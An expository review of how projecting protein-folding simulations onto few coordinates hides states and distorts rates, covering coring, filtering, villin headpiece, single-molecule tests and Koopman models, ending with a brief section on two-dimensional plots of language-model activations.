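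Auer and colleagues drew two disconnectivity graphs from the same trajectory. They made the first by grouping snapshots according to the distances between corresponding atoms. It has a large branch for the helix and three smaller ones for three-stranded β-sheets with strands of different lengths. They made the second by defining each state by three counts: hydrophobic contacts, hydrogen bonds between residues close together along the chain, and hydrogen bonds between residues farther apart. The three sheets share a single branch in this graph because the counts don't depend on where the bonds are within each category.

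The merged branch has nearly the right population. Its total weight is 2,565, compared with 2,179 for the three separate sheets, a free-energy difference of 0.16 kT. But it doesn't show that the sheets are separate states with barriers between them. The grouping by atomic distances instead splits the extended chain into so many small groups that this state doesn't appear as a branch, whereas the three numbers show it clearly.

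Auer and colleagues used the three numbers for the rest of their study because they needed collective variables along which to push the chain over high barriers. A single branch for all the sheets is probably good enough for comparing helices with sheets at different temperatures, but it is a weaker basis for their claim that the landscape becomes only moderately more complex as the chain grows. They counted 5, 18 and 38 minima for chains of 24, 36 and 48 residues, while the number of prominent branches rose only from two to four. The three numbers had already merged three sheets in the shortest chain, so the counts for the longer ones may be too low by even more, because a longer chain can place the same number of bonds in many more ways.

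## Villin headpiece: lost states and transitions that never happened

Auer and colleagues' three numbers merged three β-sheets into one branch, but the branch still had nearly the right population. Projection can distort rates more. A projected trajectory can seem to jump between states while the molecule stays in the same one, and these false jumps make its motion look too fast. In *Lost in Projection?*, Sartore, Nagel and colleagues (2026) showed this on a model with three wells and then on villin headpiece, a small protein that folds within microseconds. They also compared two ways to correct the error.

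### Three wells along three axes

The model is a single particle on a surface with two coordinates, x and y. The particle drifts downhill while random noise pushes it about. The surface has three wells, separated by barriers of about 4 kT. With only two coordinates, a good single axis is easy to find. Sartore and colleagues use one they call s, which runs straight from the first well to the second, then turns and runs straight to the third. The profile along s has all three wells, and the barriers keep their height. A particle that passes the top of a barrier continues to the bottom of the next well without immediately turning back.

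The profile along x still has three wells, but the barriers are only about 1 kT high. Along r, a tilted axis, one barrier disappears, leaving only two wells. All three profiles come from the same simulation.

As in the winding map of the first section, the barriers shrink because the value of x at the top of a barrier also occurs on the flanks of the wells on either side.

### How one fluctuation becomes two transitions

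To follow the particle along x, the analyst cuts the axis at the top of each barrier and labels every frame by the side it falls on. Suppose the particle is in well 1 and fluctuates slightly past the cut. Its y coordinate still places it in well 1, but its label is now 2. A frame or two later it drifts back, and the label returns to 1. The labelled trajectory now contains two transitions that the particle never made. Each excursion also splits one long stay into two short ones, so the states seem to have shorter lifetimes than they do.

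In this invented example, a particle switches between two equal wells once every 1,000 frames on average. In either well, each frame independently has a 5% chance of falling on the wrong side of the cut. The labels then change about 96 times in 1,000 frames, so the particle seems to stay in a well for about ten frames instead of 1,000.

A transition matrix built from these labels inherits the error. Its eigenvalue λ gives the implied timescale by the formula

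t = −τ / ln λ(τ),

where τ is the lag time. With two equal states, λ is the probability that two frames a time τ apart have the same label, minus the probability that their labels differ. For the wells themselves λ is 0.998^τ, so t is 500 frames at every lag. (This is half the average stay, because moves in both directions help to even out the populations.) But each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, and comparing two of them multiplies λ by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

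| Lag time (frames) | λ from the labels | Implied timescale (frames) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.808 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 43 |
| 100 | 0.663 | 243 |
| 1,000 | 0.109 | 452 |

A longer lag helps because the factor of 0.81 enters only once, however far apart the two frames are. But according to *Projected and Hidden Markov Models for calculating kinetics and metastable states* (2013), the error in an implied timescale generally shrinks only in inverse proportion to the lag. Here the lag has to reach about 1,000 frames, twice the relaxation time, before the estimated timescale is within 10% of the true value. A model with that lag cannot describe anything faster. The timescales from raw labels along x in the three-well model also need a long lag to converge.

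### Why the timescales are too short and never too long

The error is in the same direction for any system at equilibrium whose motion is reversible, meaning that each move is as frequent as its reverse. In such a system, the eigenvalue of the slowest process is the highest correlation that any non-constant function of the configuration can have with its own value a time τ later. Projection restricts the choice to functions of the collective variable, so the eigenvalue can only fall or stay the same, and so can the implied timescale.

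Noé and Nüske (2012), in *A variational approach to modeling slow processes in stochastic dynamical systems*, proved this bound in a few lines. They take any function with mean zero and variance one and write it as a sum of the system's eigenfunctions with weights aᵢ, whose squares add up to one. Its correlation over the time τ is then

Σ aᵢ²λᵢ ≤ λ₂ Σ aᵢ² = λ₂,

where λ₂ is the largest eigenvalue after the trivial one, λ₁ = 1, which belongs to the constant function.

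*On finding optimal collective variables for complex systems* (2024) extends the result from the slowest process to all the others. It also proves that computing a smaller set of collective variables from the first can only shorten the timescales further. Similarly, if both end states are regions of the collective variable, the projected transition rate equals the true rate plus a term that is never negative. This term measures how far the projected model's committor, the probability of reaching one end state before the other, differs from the true one.

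Both errors can be zero. If the eigenfunction of a slow process is a function of the collective variable, projection leaves the timescale of that process exactly right. Likewise, the rate is exactly right if the committor is a function of the collective variable, which is why the folding-probability axis worked so well for beta3s. The bound also means that a taller barrier on a projected profile, like the one in the map with the narrow gate, doesn't make the projected model relax too slowly.

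### Coring and filtering

The older repair, coring, corrects the state labels. *The mechanism of RNA base fraying* (2018) describes its geometric form, in which the analyst marks a core region inside each state and counts a transition only when the trajectory goes from one core to another. Leaving a core and returning to it does not count. Cores are hard to draw in many dimensions, so dynamical coring uses a time criterion instead, and a new label counts only if it lasts for a minimum period, the coring time.

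The two-well example has about 48 false excursions in every 1,000 frames. If a new label has to last three frames, only about one false excursion remains in every 8,400 frames. The example treats frames as independent, but false excursions in real data last longer, so real data need longer coring times. With a coring time of ten frames, Sartore and colleagues removed most of the false transitions along x in the three-well model, and the timescales matched those of the full surface.

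The coring time should be as short as possible because the model cannot capture anything that happens faster. *Real-time observation of ligand-induced allosteric transitions in a PDZ domain* (2020) shows how to choose it for a seven-state model. False crossings make the probability of staying in a state drop steeply at first, and then real departures make it fall more slowly. The steep drop disappeared at a coring time of one nanosecond. Some of the quick returns that coring deletes may be real, since molecules in a liquid often turn back at the top of a barrier. Weare and Dinner say this is why transition state theory generally overestimates rates.

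Coring cannot recover the missing state along the tilted axis r, because it only moves frames between existing states and the profile has two instead of three. The trajectory along r still shows signs of a third state, since the particle lingers around three different values.

Gaussian filtering uses this information before the analyst defines any states. It replaces the coordinate at each moment with a weighted average over nearby frames:

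x(t) → Σⱼ w(tⱼ − t) x(tⱼ), with w(u) = exp(−u²/2σ²) / √(2πσ²).

The weights w follow a bell curve of width σ, and Sartore and colleagues define the length of the filter window as 2σ. Averaging shrinks the fast fluctuations but hardly changes the position the particle fluctuates around, provided the particle stays near that position for much longer than the window.

Suppose two equally populated wells each produce a bell-shaped distribution along the axis, with centres 1.5 standard deviations apart. Their sum has a single peak, because two equal bell curves form separate peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Averaging over four independent frames halves the standard deviation, so the centres are now three standard deviations apart and the second peak appears. In the three-well model, a window of four frames along r was enough to recover the third state,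 although its timescale became constant only with a window of 20 frames.

### Counting folding events in villin

The villin headpiece fragment HP35 has 35 residues, which form three helices around a hydrophobic core. D. E. Shaw Research published a 300-microsecond trajectory, simulated at 360 kelvin, of a fast-folding variant in which norleucine, a non-standard amino acid, replaces two lysines. Nagel, Sartore and Stock (2023), in *Towards a Benchmark for Markov State Models*, count 33 folding and 32 unfolding events in this trajectory. The simulated protein melts at 370 kelvin and folds in 1.8 microseconds, compared with 361 kelvin and 0.7 microseconds in experiments.

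Sartore and colleagues tracked the 42 native contacts that are present for more than 30% of the simulation. They called the protein folded when more than about 70% of these contacts had formed, and unfolded when fewer than about 30% had. Despite the wide gap between these limits, the raw data gave twice the correct number of folding events. The count fell as they lengthened the filter window and settled at about 30 once the window reached four nanoseconds, which corresponds to a folding time of about two microseconds.

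Doubling the count halves the folding time, to about one microsecond. That is closer to the experimental value, so choosing the count that best matched experiment would have meant choosing the wrong one here.

### Three native states that looked like one

To find the states of HP35, Sartore and colleagues filtered the 42 contact distances, applied principal component analysis and kept the first five components, which carry about 80% of the correlation. They counted how many other frames lay within a fixed distance of each frame, and used these counts as densities to locate the free-energy minima. Every minimum with at least 0.01% of the frames became a microstate, so the number of microstates wasn't fixed in advance.

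| Filter window | Microstates | Native-like states after lumping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | The main three merged into one |
| 4 nanoseconds | 547 | Three separate states |
| 10 nanoseconds | 990 | Three separate states |

In the last step, they repeatedly merged the least stable state into the one it most often jumped to, until 12 states were left. The three native-like states differ mainly in the details of helix 1. Together they hold 62% of the population in the benchmark model of Nagel and colleagues, which uses the four-nanosecond window. Without the filter, the analysis puts all three into one state, and the states in the unfolded basin are less distinct. It still ends with 12 states, so the problem can't be detected from the number of states.

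Coring the raw microstates for four nanoseconds gave virtually the same timescales as filtering with a window of that length. But the 12 states had almost the same structures as those from the uncorrected data, and the native-like states were still merged. The lambda repressor model had two native states that differed in one small loop, and the usual variables did not distinguish them. In HP35 the contact distances do differ between the native-like states, but fast fluctuations hide the difference.

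How coring is applied also matters. Imposing a four-nanosecond requirement all at once reassigns 15% of the HP35 frames, while raising it step by step to four nanoseconds reassigns only 9% and gives the same time resolution.

### What filtering costs

The HP35 trajectory has a frame every 0.2 nanoseconds, so a four-nanosecond filter window spans 20 frames. Most of the folding process is slow enough to remain visible after filtering. In the model of Nagel and colleagues, the unfolded chain takes about 150 nanoseconds to collapse into a compact but still unfolded shape, about 1.7 microseconds more to escape the unfolded basin, and a further 100 nanoseconds to settle into the native state. But the crossing itself takes only nanoseconds, during which most of the contacts form together. The filter blurs the order in which they form, which may be what a researcher most wants to know.

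Filtering can also make dynamics look slower than they are. Noise without memory, once filtered with a 4-nanosecond window, has an implied timescale of 16 nanoseconds at a lag of 1 nanosecond, but only 1.6 nanoseconds at a lag of 10. The variational bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies to functions of a single configuration, and a filtered value also depends on earlier and later frames. Sartore and colleagues advise keeping the lag longer than the window, and they used 10 nanoseconds for HP35. The protein's slowest processes take 0.1 to about 2 microseconds, so this effect can't explain much of the improvement with the 4-nanosecond window.

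### More microstates and more truth

Increasing the number of microstates from 32 to 547 added real information. The finer model separated native-like states with distinct structures, and Nagel and colleagues cite several experiments that found substates in the native basin. Its slowest timescale was also clearly longer, which by the variational bound normally means that the model has lost less information.

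The further rise to 990 was less useful. The slowest timescale grew only modestly, and the first six states stayed virtually the same, but two of the rare intermediates merged. The model also no longer clearly separated the completely unfolded chain from one with contacts between helices 2 and 3, even though forming those contacts is the most likely first step of folding. Sartore and colleagues consider four nanoseconds the "sweet spot" for this protein.

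Some microstates may be artifacts of the filter. When the protein jumps between two distant states, its averaged coordinates pass through the values in between. At about four nanoseconds each, the 65 folding and unfolding events alone would supply 0.09% of the frames, nine times the minimum for a microstate. These frames are probably too scattered to form many dense groups, but the number of microstates alone doesn't rule out that some arose this way.

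Limited data can also make a model look more accurate than it is. McGibbon and Pande (2014), in *Variational cross-validation of slow dynamical modes in molecular kinetics*, score a model by the sum of its largest eigenvalues. This score cannot exceed its true value with unlimited data, but it can with a finite trajectory, because the model also fits chance fluctuations. Beyond some number of states, adding more keeps raising the score on the original data but makes the model less accurate on new data. McGibbon and Pande therefore build the model from one part of the trajectories and score it on the rest.

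Developers of Markov models disagree about how many states to use. Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, collect 11 separate statements on such questions and deliberately offer no consensus. Gregory Bowman uses thousands to tens of thousands of states to predict experimental results, because all the configurations in a small state should give the same signal. He then groups them into tens of states for interpretation. Vincent Voelz warns that the slowest motion in the data is often not the interesting one, since in a large set of short simulations it may be a single protein that happened to unfold. A model with many states and long timescales can therefore still give a good description of the wrong process.

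### States with nearly the same coordinates

Filtering separates states only if their average positions differ along the chosen axes. Diez, Dethloff and Stock (2025), in *Recovering Hidden Degrees of Freedom Using Gaussian Processes*, tried to recover states whose averages barely differ. Their test model is a particle moving among four wells in three dimensions. Wells 3 and 4 are far apart along z but lie almost on top of each other in the xy-plane. The particle has to pass through wells 1 and 2 to get from one to the other.

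Wells 3 and 4 look like a single state in the xy-plane, but where a particle goes after leaving that state depends on where it came from. A particle that entered from well 1 is in a different hidden well from one that entered from well 2, and each tends to leave the way it came. Diez and colleagues use this dependence to tell wells 3 and 4 apart.

Their method starts from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each frame into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the frame from them. An ordinary autoencoder treats the frames as unrelated, and it could not separate wells 3 and 4. Diez and colleagues added a Gaussian process, a statistical model that favours similar numbers for frames close together in time. For two frames a time Δ apart, it expects a correlation of

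(1 + √3Δ/ℓ) exp(−√3Δ/ℓ),

which falls to 0.48 when Δ equals the chosen timescale ℓ. From the xy-data and the order of the frames, the network recovered all four states. Their populations and slowest timescale matched those of the full model, while the faster processes agreed only roughly.

The test is slightly easier than it sounds, because wells 3 and 4 are 0.24 apart along y in the formula for the surface, compared with 5 along z, and averaging over many frames can reveal such a small offset. The analyst also has to choose ℓ. Diez and colleagues set it to the average lifetime of the visible states, so the analyst needs a rough idea of the slow motion in advance.

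They then applied it to T4 lysozyme, an enzyme of 164 residues whose two halves open and close like a mouth. A 50-microsecond simulation contains about ten of these transitions. On a surface whose axes are a distance across the mouth and a distance at the hinge, the enzyme has one open and one closed state. The network split the open state into two substates. The enzyme closed from only one of them, and the other seemed to be a dead end.

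The smoothing might have created the split, because ℓ was set to seven microseconds and an open or closed state lasts only five on average. Diez and colleagues therefore checked the split against a group of contacts elsewhere in the protein, which they had not given to the network. These contacts also have two states, which match the two open substates, and every opening and closing happened while the contacts were in the same one of those states. This is good evidence that the substates are real. The evidence that one of them is isolated is weaker, because it comes from only ten transitions in a single trajectory.

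The ordinary correlation matrix had shown no significant link between those contacts and the mouth. The state of the contacts determines whether the mouth can move, not whether it is open at a given moment, so comparing the two frame by frame reveals little about their connection.

### Memory as a sign of a missing coordinate

An analyst can look for this kind of dependence on the past without knowing what is missing. In the two-well example, the eigenvalue computed from the labels is 0.808 at a lag of one frame, so a memoryless model predicts 0.808² = 0.65 at two frames. The actual value at two frames is 0.81. This mismatch shows that the labels omit something that affects the particle's next move, in this case the well it is really in.

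Researchers can also put the memory into the model. A generalized master equation calculates how the populations P change from their present and past values:

dP/dt = ∫₀ᵗ K(t′) P(t − t′) dt′.

The memory kernel K(t′) gives the influence of the populations a time t′ ago.

Michael O'Connor and Xuhui Huang argue in the collection by Zuckerman and colleagues that projection onto a few states inevitably creates memory. A standard Markov model works only if its lag is long enough for the memory to fade. Better states shorten the memory, but O'Connor and Huang don't expect to eliminate it, and they think future models will increasingly include it. Bettina Keller considers the memory terms a valuable guide to how good the collective variables are. Christof Schütte would rather search for collective variables whose own motion reproduces the slow timescales. Daniel Zuckerman proposes dropping the memoryless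 assumption and combining two transition matrices, one from equilibrium data and one from trajectories that restart at the beginning whenever they reach the end state. With unlimited data, this gives exact average transition times at any lag.

The kernel is harder to read than Keller's suggestion implies, because a worse projection can have a shorter memory. In their earlier paper on Markov-type models, Sartore and colleagues computed the kernel for the first section's chain of four states merged into two. When jumps between the merged states were as likely as jumps inside them, simple counting made the slowest timescale about 43% too short, and the memory faded in 2.8 steps. When jumps between them were five times as likely as jumps inside them, the error was the 87% mentioned in the first section and the kernel was about twenty times as large, but the memory faded in only 0.8 steps.

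Adding a memory kernel to the model also did not fully correct for the lost states. In the worse case, the timescale was still 27% too short. A calculation that followed all four original states and merged them only at the end closely matched the correct value.

Memoryless jumps in a projection are weak evidence that it shows every state and barrier. If two merged states have the same rates of escape to every other state, the projected jumps are memoryless even though the states are distinct. A collective variable that never changes, like the column number in the first grid map, is also memoryless, whatever barrier it hides.

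## Folding along one coordinate: where it suffices and where it fails

A coordinate that hides states can still predict how fast a protein folds. In *Reduction of All-Atom Protein Folding Dynamics to One-Dimensional Diffusion*, Zheng and Best (2015) modelled the folding of ten small proteins as diffusion along the fraction of native contacts, Q, and compared the results with all-atom simulations in water. The model needs only the free-energy profile and a diffusion coefficient.

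The model reproduced the folding rates and the durations of transition paths, the brief parts of a trajectory in which the protein leaves one state and reaches the other without turning back. In the most detailed comparison, it also reproduced the propagators, which give the distribution of Q a fixed time after the protein had a particular value of Q, and so test the motion all along the axis. The average diffusion coefficient was lower for longer chains, as the theory behind the folding funnel predicts.

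The exception was the protein NuG2, for which diffusion along Q gave the wrong transition-path durations. Zheng and Best designed an improved coordinate, Qopt, that gave the right ones. NuG2 is therefore evidence against using Q, but not against using a single coordinate. Q's failure could be detected only because the simulation had recorded the true durations.

Jacobs and Shakhnovich criticize one-dimensional models but accept part of this result. They agree that for many small proteins the number of native contacts locates the transition state, the set of configurations from which the protein is equally likely to fold or unfold. They also expect the smallest, fastest-folding proteins to have only one or two loops whose formation dominates the folding rate, which leaves few intermediate barriers for a projection to hide.

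### A test on single molecules

In 2016, experimenters directly tested one-dimensional diffusion on the prion protein PrP, whose folded part has 104 residues in three helices, two strands and several loops. They attached a piece of DNA to each end of a hamster PrP molecule and fixed each piece to a bead held by focused laser beams (optical tweezers). Under a constant pull of 9 to 10 piconewtons, the molecule kept switching between its folded and unfolded states. The coordinate x was the molecule's length along the direction of the pull.

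The test uses the folding probability φ(x), the chance that a molecule at x reaches the folded state before the unfolded one. For diffusion with a constant coefficient, the profile F alone determines it:

φ(x) = ∫ exp(F/kT) dx from the unfolded state to x, divided by the same integral from the unfolded state to the folded state.

A molecule at x is on a transition path if it came from one state and will reach the other. If x is all that matters, the past and the future are independent, so the chance that the molecule came from the unfolded state and will go on to fold is (1 − φ)φ. The reverse journey is equally likely at equilibrium. Hence

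p(transition path | x) = 2φ(x)[1 − φ(x)],

which peaks at 0.5 where φ is one half. A poor coordinate gives a lower peak, because many of the molecules at the top of the apparent barrier are really fluctuating inside one of the states. In the first section's winding map, for example, a molecule in the middle column is on a transition path only 22% of the time.

The PrP data included 3,759 transitions. The measured probability peaked at about 0.45, near the barrier, and the whole curve matched the prediction in position, height and width. The experimenters had obtained the profile separately, by pulling molecules apart, so this agreement was not guaranteed. They also calculated φ directly from the recorded trajectories, and it matched the φ from the profile.

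This is strong evidence that one coordinate can describe how a fairly complex protein crosses its barrier. But PrP also forms short-lived misfolded states, and the experimenters removed their influence by calculating the distribution of lengths from the profile, which came from pulling experiments that had excluded those states. The result therefore applies only to the route between the folded and unfolded states. The formula also contains no times, so a model could pass this test and still wrongly predict how long a crossing takes.

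The same test gave a mixed result for a leucine zipper, a protein of two coiled helices that has an intermediate state. Length was a reasonable coordinate between the most folded state and the intermediate. It failed between the intermediate and the unfolded state, where the molecule entered the barrier region and turned back more often than expected from the profile. Researchers running a simulation could look for a better coordinate, but in an experiment of this kind the direction of the pull fixes the coordinate.

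### Two probes that give different rates

Another experimental test is to follow the same protein with two kinds of signal after a sudden rise in temperature, as the population relaxes towards a new balance of folded and unfolded molecules. If one high barrier separates the two states, the proteins on each side settle quickly. After that, the signals change only because molecules cross the barrier, so both should give the same rate.

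Liu and colleagues (2009) compared two probes on α3D, a designed protein. Fluorescence responds to how exposed a particular side chain is to water, while infrared absorption responds to hydrogen bonds along the whole backbone. The rates measured with the two probes agreed only at the lowest temperature. They concluded that no one-dimensional free-energy surface could account for both sets of measurements.

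Two different rates do not by themselves prove that there is a second dimension. On a one-dimensional surface with a low barrier, proteins spend noticeable time between the states, and probes that respond at different points along the axis can give different rates. The conclusion therefore depends on which one-dimensional surfaces Liu and colleagues could rule out. It also concerns a protein that folds over a low barrier or none, whereas PrP switched between two well-separated states.

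### How much crossing times vary

Transition-path times give a more general test, because it doesn't require fitting a profile. Berezhkovskii and Makarov, in *On distributions of barrier crossing times as observed in single-molecule studies*, describe the spread of these times by the coefficient of variation,

C = standard deviation / mean.

C is zero if all crossings take equally long and one if their durations follow an exponential distribution. Satija, Berezhkovskii and Makarov (2020) proved in *Broad distributions of transition-path times are fingerprints of multidimensionality* that C cannot exceed one for diffusion along any one-dimensional profile, however rugged. A value above one therefore means the motion is not one-dimensional diffusion.

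One can see why by dividing the axis into narrow bins. A molecule that moves only between neighbouring bins cannot skip any of them. For a chain of this kind, the crossing time has the same distribution as the sum of several independent exponential waits. If the average waits are τ₁, τ₂ and so on, then

C² = Σ τᵢ² / (Σ τᵢ)².

C is at most one, because the sum of the squares of positive numbers never exceeds the square of their sum. It comes close to one when a single wait takes up nearly all the time, as when a deep valley on the way traps the molecule. According to Berezhkovskii and Makarov, a higher barrier gives a smaller C.

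With parallel routes, C can exceed this limit. Suppose that 80% of crossings take a route that lasts 1 microsecond on average, the rest take one that lasts 10, and C is 0.5 on each route. Over all crossings, the average is 2.8 microseconds and the standard deviation is 4.3, so C is 1.5. A distribution this broad is evidence of more than one dimension. If both routes had the same average duration, however, C would stay at 0.5, so a narrow distribution does not show that there is only one route.

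Satija and colleagues often found C above one in atomistic simulations of proteins. This need not contradict the agreement Zheng and Best found on transition-path durations, since a model can get the average duration right and the spread wrong. But it limits what that agreement can show about the number of routes.

Measuring C requires separating successful crossings from failed attempts. *The significance of fuzzy boundaries of the barrier regions in single-molecule measurements* (2024) points out that the time molecules take to leave the barrier region can vary widely even in one-dimensional diffusion. Counting failed attempts as crossings could therefore suggest a second dimension that isn't there.

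### A barrier of 5.4 kT that looks like 0.4 kT

Researchers can also estimate a barrier's height from crossing times, because the shape of their distribution depends on it. Jacobs and Shakhnovich note that these estimates often differ from the barrier height on the profile from the same experiment. They looked for an explanation in an all-atom simulation of ubiquitin that contained ten folding and unfolding transitions. The average crossing took 2.43 microseconds, about 1/300 of the wait between transitions.

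They compared two models. The first is diffusion along the number of native contacts, with a constant diffusion coefficient, and the second is a network of partly folded states. To define these states, they divided ubiquitin's native contacts into seven groups that lie next to each other in the folded structure, and counted a group as formed when at least six of its contacts were present. Each state is a combination of formed groups, and each step adds or removes one group. The rate of each step depends only on the free energies of the two states it connects and on one overall speed.

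| Source of the crossing times | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| Diffusion along native contacts | 0.39 |
| Network of partly folded states | 0.91 |
| All-atom simulation | 1.21 ± 0.45 |

The network is much closer to the simulation. The one-dimensional profile has a barrier of 5.37 kT, and with that height the standard formula for crossing a single smooth barrier fits the times from the diffusion model. Fitting the same formula to the times from the network gives a barrier of only 0.43 kT, although the easiest path through the network also climbs more than 5 kT. An experimenter who relied on the formula would miss nearly the whole barrier, and using the fitted height in the rate formula of transition state theory would give a predicted folding rate about 140 times too high.

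Intermediate barriers cause most of this error. When Jacobs and Shakhnovich allowed only the easiest path through the network, the distribution of times hardly changed, so the parallel paths were not responsible. When they added five small barriers to an artificial one-dimensional profile without changing its maximum height, the coefficient rose from 0.36 to 0.47. The formula assumes a single smooth barrier, so it fails when a molecule has to wait at several places along the way.

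Ubiquitin is therefore better evidence for hidden barriers than for a second dimension. Its measured coefficient is above one, but with only ten crossings the uncertainty easily includes values below one. Jacobs and Shakhnovich also think a diffusion coefficient that varies along the axis would probably make the two models' predictions agree, but they object that finding this coefficient requires data on the motion.

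The number of contacts fluctuates quickly even while ubiquitin stays in one partly folded state. When Jacobs and Shakhnovich set the diffusion model's constant coefficient to match these fluctuations, the model also predicted folding that was orders of magnitude too fast. The network can have both fast fluctuations and slow folding, because the fluctuations take place within its states.

An experiment on a designed protein shows how such barriers can escape notice. *Slow Transition Path Times Reveal a Complex Folding Barrier* describes a profile, measured with optical tweezers, that has one smooth barrier of 8.8 kT. The protein spends only about 0.01% of its time crossing the barrier, too little for the data to show any smaller bumps at the top. But crossings were slower than expected for a smooth barrier. The folding rate and the crossing times gave nearly the same diffusion coefficient,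 so a smooth profile with a low coefficient could still fit both. A low coefficient can therefore reproduce the effect of small barriers that the profile doesn't show.

### Friction that depends on the past

The agreement that Zheng and Best found for folding rates has also met a challenge. As a protein moves along Q, the rest of the chain and the water resist the motion, and they take time to respond. The resisting force then depends on earlier velocities v as well as the present one:

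friction force at time t = −∫₀^∞ Γ(t′) v(t − t′) dt′,

where Γ(t′) is the influence of the velocity a time t′ ago. Ordinary diffusion assumes that the response is immediate, so that only the total friction, the integral of Γ, matters.

*Fast protein folding is governed by memory-dependent friction* (2022) applies this equation to all-atom simulations of fast-folding proteins, again with Q as the coordinate. *Memory and Friction* (2024), a review, reports that these proteins fold and unfold up to ten times faster than memoryless diffusion predicts. A plausible reason is that a quick crossing ends before the surroundings can fully resist it.

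Ignoring memory makes the motion look too slow here, but too fast in the previous section, because the two calculations hold different things fixed. A Markov model is built by counting how often the projected trajectory changes state, and false crossings inflate the count. The friction calculation keeps the total friction but sets its response time to zero, so the full friction acts on the molecule as it crosses, when only part of it should.

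Zheng and Best may have gotten the right rates from ordinary diffusion because a coefficient chosen to match the observed motion can absorb some of the effect of memory, while one calculated from the total friction cannot. That also makes the coefficient harder to interpret. According to *Reaction-Coordinate-Dependent Non-Markovian Friction Governs Protein-Folding Dynamics* (2026), ignoring memory can make friction appear to vary along the coordinate when it does not. This could account for some of the variation that Hinczewski and colleagues found along their helix coordinates. But real variation is also possible, and the 2026 paper extends the equation to allow different friction in the folded and unfolded states, which earlier applications to folding did not.

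### Finding hidden states from the order of events

Crossing times can show that one dimension is not enough, but they don't show where the missing states are. *Towards Markov-State Holography* (Zhao, Makarov and Godec, 2025) presents a method that tests each observed state separately, using only the order in which the molecule visits the states. If a state has no hidden parts, the probability of each next move is the same however the molecule got there. The method therefore sorts visits to a state by history and compares these probabilities.

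Zhao and colleagues' example has seven states, but an observer can distinguish only three, a, b and c, which lie in a row. State a is a single state, while b and c each contain three hidden ones. Their transition probabilities imply that a molecule in b goes to c next with probability 0.50 if it came from a, and 0.71 if it came from c. If b were memoryless, the probability would be 0.64 in both cases. As with the hidden wells in the previous section, the molecule tends to go back the way it came.

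Each observed probability is a weighted average of hidden ones, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. In the example, the hidden probabilities of moving from b to c range from 0.43 to 0.86. Longer histories give more distinct values, and the distribution of these values stops changing noticeably after about five steps, which indicates how far back the memory reaches. Zhao and colleagues proved that the distribution settles in this way if at least one observed state has no hidden parts, even if the analyst doesn't know which one.

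Long histories are rare, so with limited data their estimated probabilities scatter by chance. This scatter should have a single centre, whereas hidden paths can produce separate peaks that change with the length of the history. A single peak does not rule out hidden states with identical exit probabilities. Zhao and colleagues suggest also checking the move after next, which can reveal some of these states but not all.

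The method also needs an observed state with at least two exits. If a trajectory has only two labels, folded and unfolded, each must follow the other, so their order contains no information. The analyst then has to use the waiting times, which may not reveal hidden states either, as the exponential folding of the hairpins showed.

The fastest transitions can show how many states lie along a route. In *Direct detection of molecular intermediates from first-passage times*, Thorneywork, Gladrow and colleagues (2020) measured how long systems take to first reach a target, in experiments that included small particles in a confined space, transport through a biological pore, and folding DNA hairpins. At short times, the distribution follows a power law whose exponent is the number of intermediate states. With no intermediate, the system needs only one jump, and the probability of arriving per unit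 time is at first constant. With one intermediate it needs two jumps, so the probability grows in proportion to t, and with two it grows as t². The quickest arrivals take the route with the fewest steps, so this count leaves out states on longer routes or in dead ends.

### A trap beside the folding route

A recent analysis of the WW domain shows what a coordinate can miss even when it captures the slowest process. Fakhoury, Sosso and Habershon (2026), in *A Simulation-Free Topological Basis for Building Compact Koopman Models of Protein Folding*, studied a fast-folding 35-residue variant with two hairpins, using two all-atom trajectories that together cover more than a millisecond.

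The Koopman operator takes any quantity computed from a configuration and gives its expected value after a lag time. Its eigenvalues yield relaxation times by the same formula as those of a transition matrix, and its eigenfunctions can serve as collective variables, ordered from the slowest process to the fastest. To approximate the eigenfunctions, Fakhoury and colleagues generated a set of reference structures with a search that took little computation and looked for paths between the unfolded and folded protein. They described each structure by its contact map, a table of which residues are close together. They then used the long trajectories to calculate how the protein moves among the 608 structures they kept.

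| Coordinate | Relaxation time | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.6 microseconds | Folded and unfolded protein |
| Second | 0.6 microseconds | A misfolded trap and everything else |
| Third | 0.2 microseconds | Two routes, which differ in which pair of strands forms first |

The profile along the first coordinate has two deep valleys and looks like that of an ordinary two-state protein. The second coordinate shows another metastable state, in which the turns of the hairpins are shifted by one residue. A protein in this state has to unfold before it can fold correctly. But along the first coordinate this state lies between the unfolded and folded states, so someone looking only at that coordinate could mistake it for a step towards folding.

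The trap is probably real, but its importance is less certain. Earlier analyses of the same trajectories did not find that exchange with the trap was slower than exchange among the folding intermediates. Fakhoury and colleagues checked their result with a 232-state Markov model, in which exchange with the trap was again the second-slowest process. But they had defined those states with their own Koopman coordinates, so the check is not fully independent. Their model does have a longer slowest relaxation time than an earlier 1,000-state model (13.8 microseconds compared with 10.2), and by the variational bound the longer time is normally more accurate.

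Fakhoury and colleagues also compared their coordinates with Q, which closely followed the slowest process in both the WW domain and a second protein, NTL9. When they used Q only to decide when each protein was folded or unfolded, the average passage times were 18 microseconds for the WW domain and 22 for NTL9, compared with 21 ± 6 and 29 ± 7 in the original analysis of the simulations. As in the two-well example, passage times are longer than the relaxation time. But Q did not show the intermediates, the trap or the different routes.

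The trap has little effect on the overall rate because exchange with it is about eighteen times faster than folding. A single coordinate is therefore enough to estimate how long a protein takes to fold, provided that it separates the two end states and the analyst either counts the transitions or uses a suitable diffusion coefficient. It cannot be used to determine how many states or folding routes the protein has, because the trap and both routes of the WW domain are compatible with the same two-valley profile and nearly the same folding time.

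## Two-dimensional pictures of language-model activations

Researchers who study language models also look for separate groups in projections of a model's internal representations, often in two dimensions.

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Meta's LLaMa-7B, each activation has 4,096 numbers. A researcher runs many texts through the model, records the activations and reduces each one to two numbers, which are plotted as a point.

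In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) did this for LLaMa-7B and GPT-2, using passages from books published before 1919. The two main parts of each block in these models are attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total. In plots of these outputs for the middle blocks, the attention and MLP outputs occupied separate regions. Ning and colleagues also found a steady progression from layer to layer, and a helix in GPT-2 that follows a token's position in the text.

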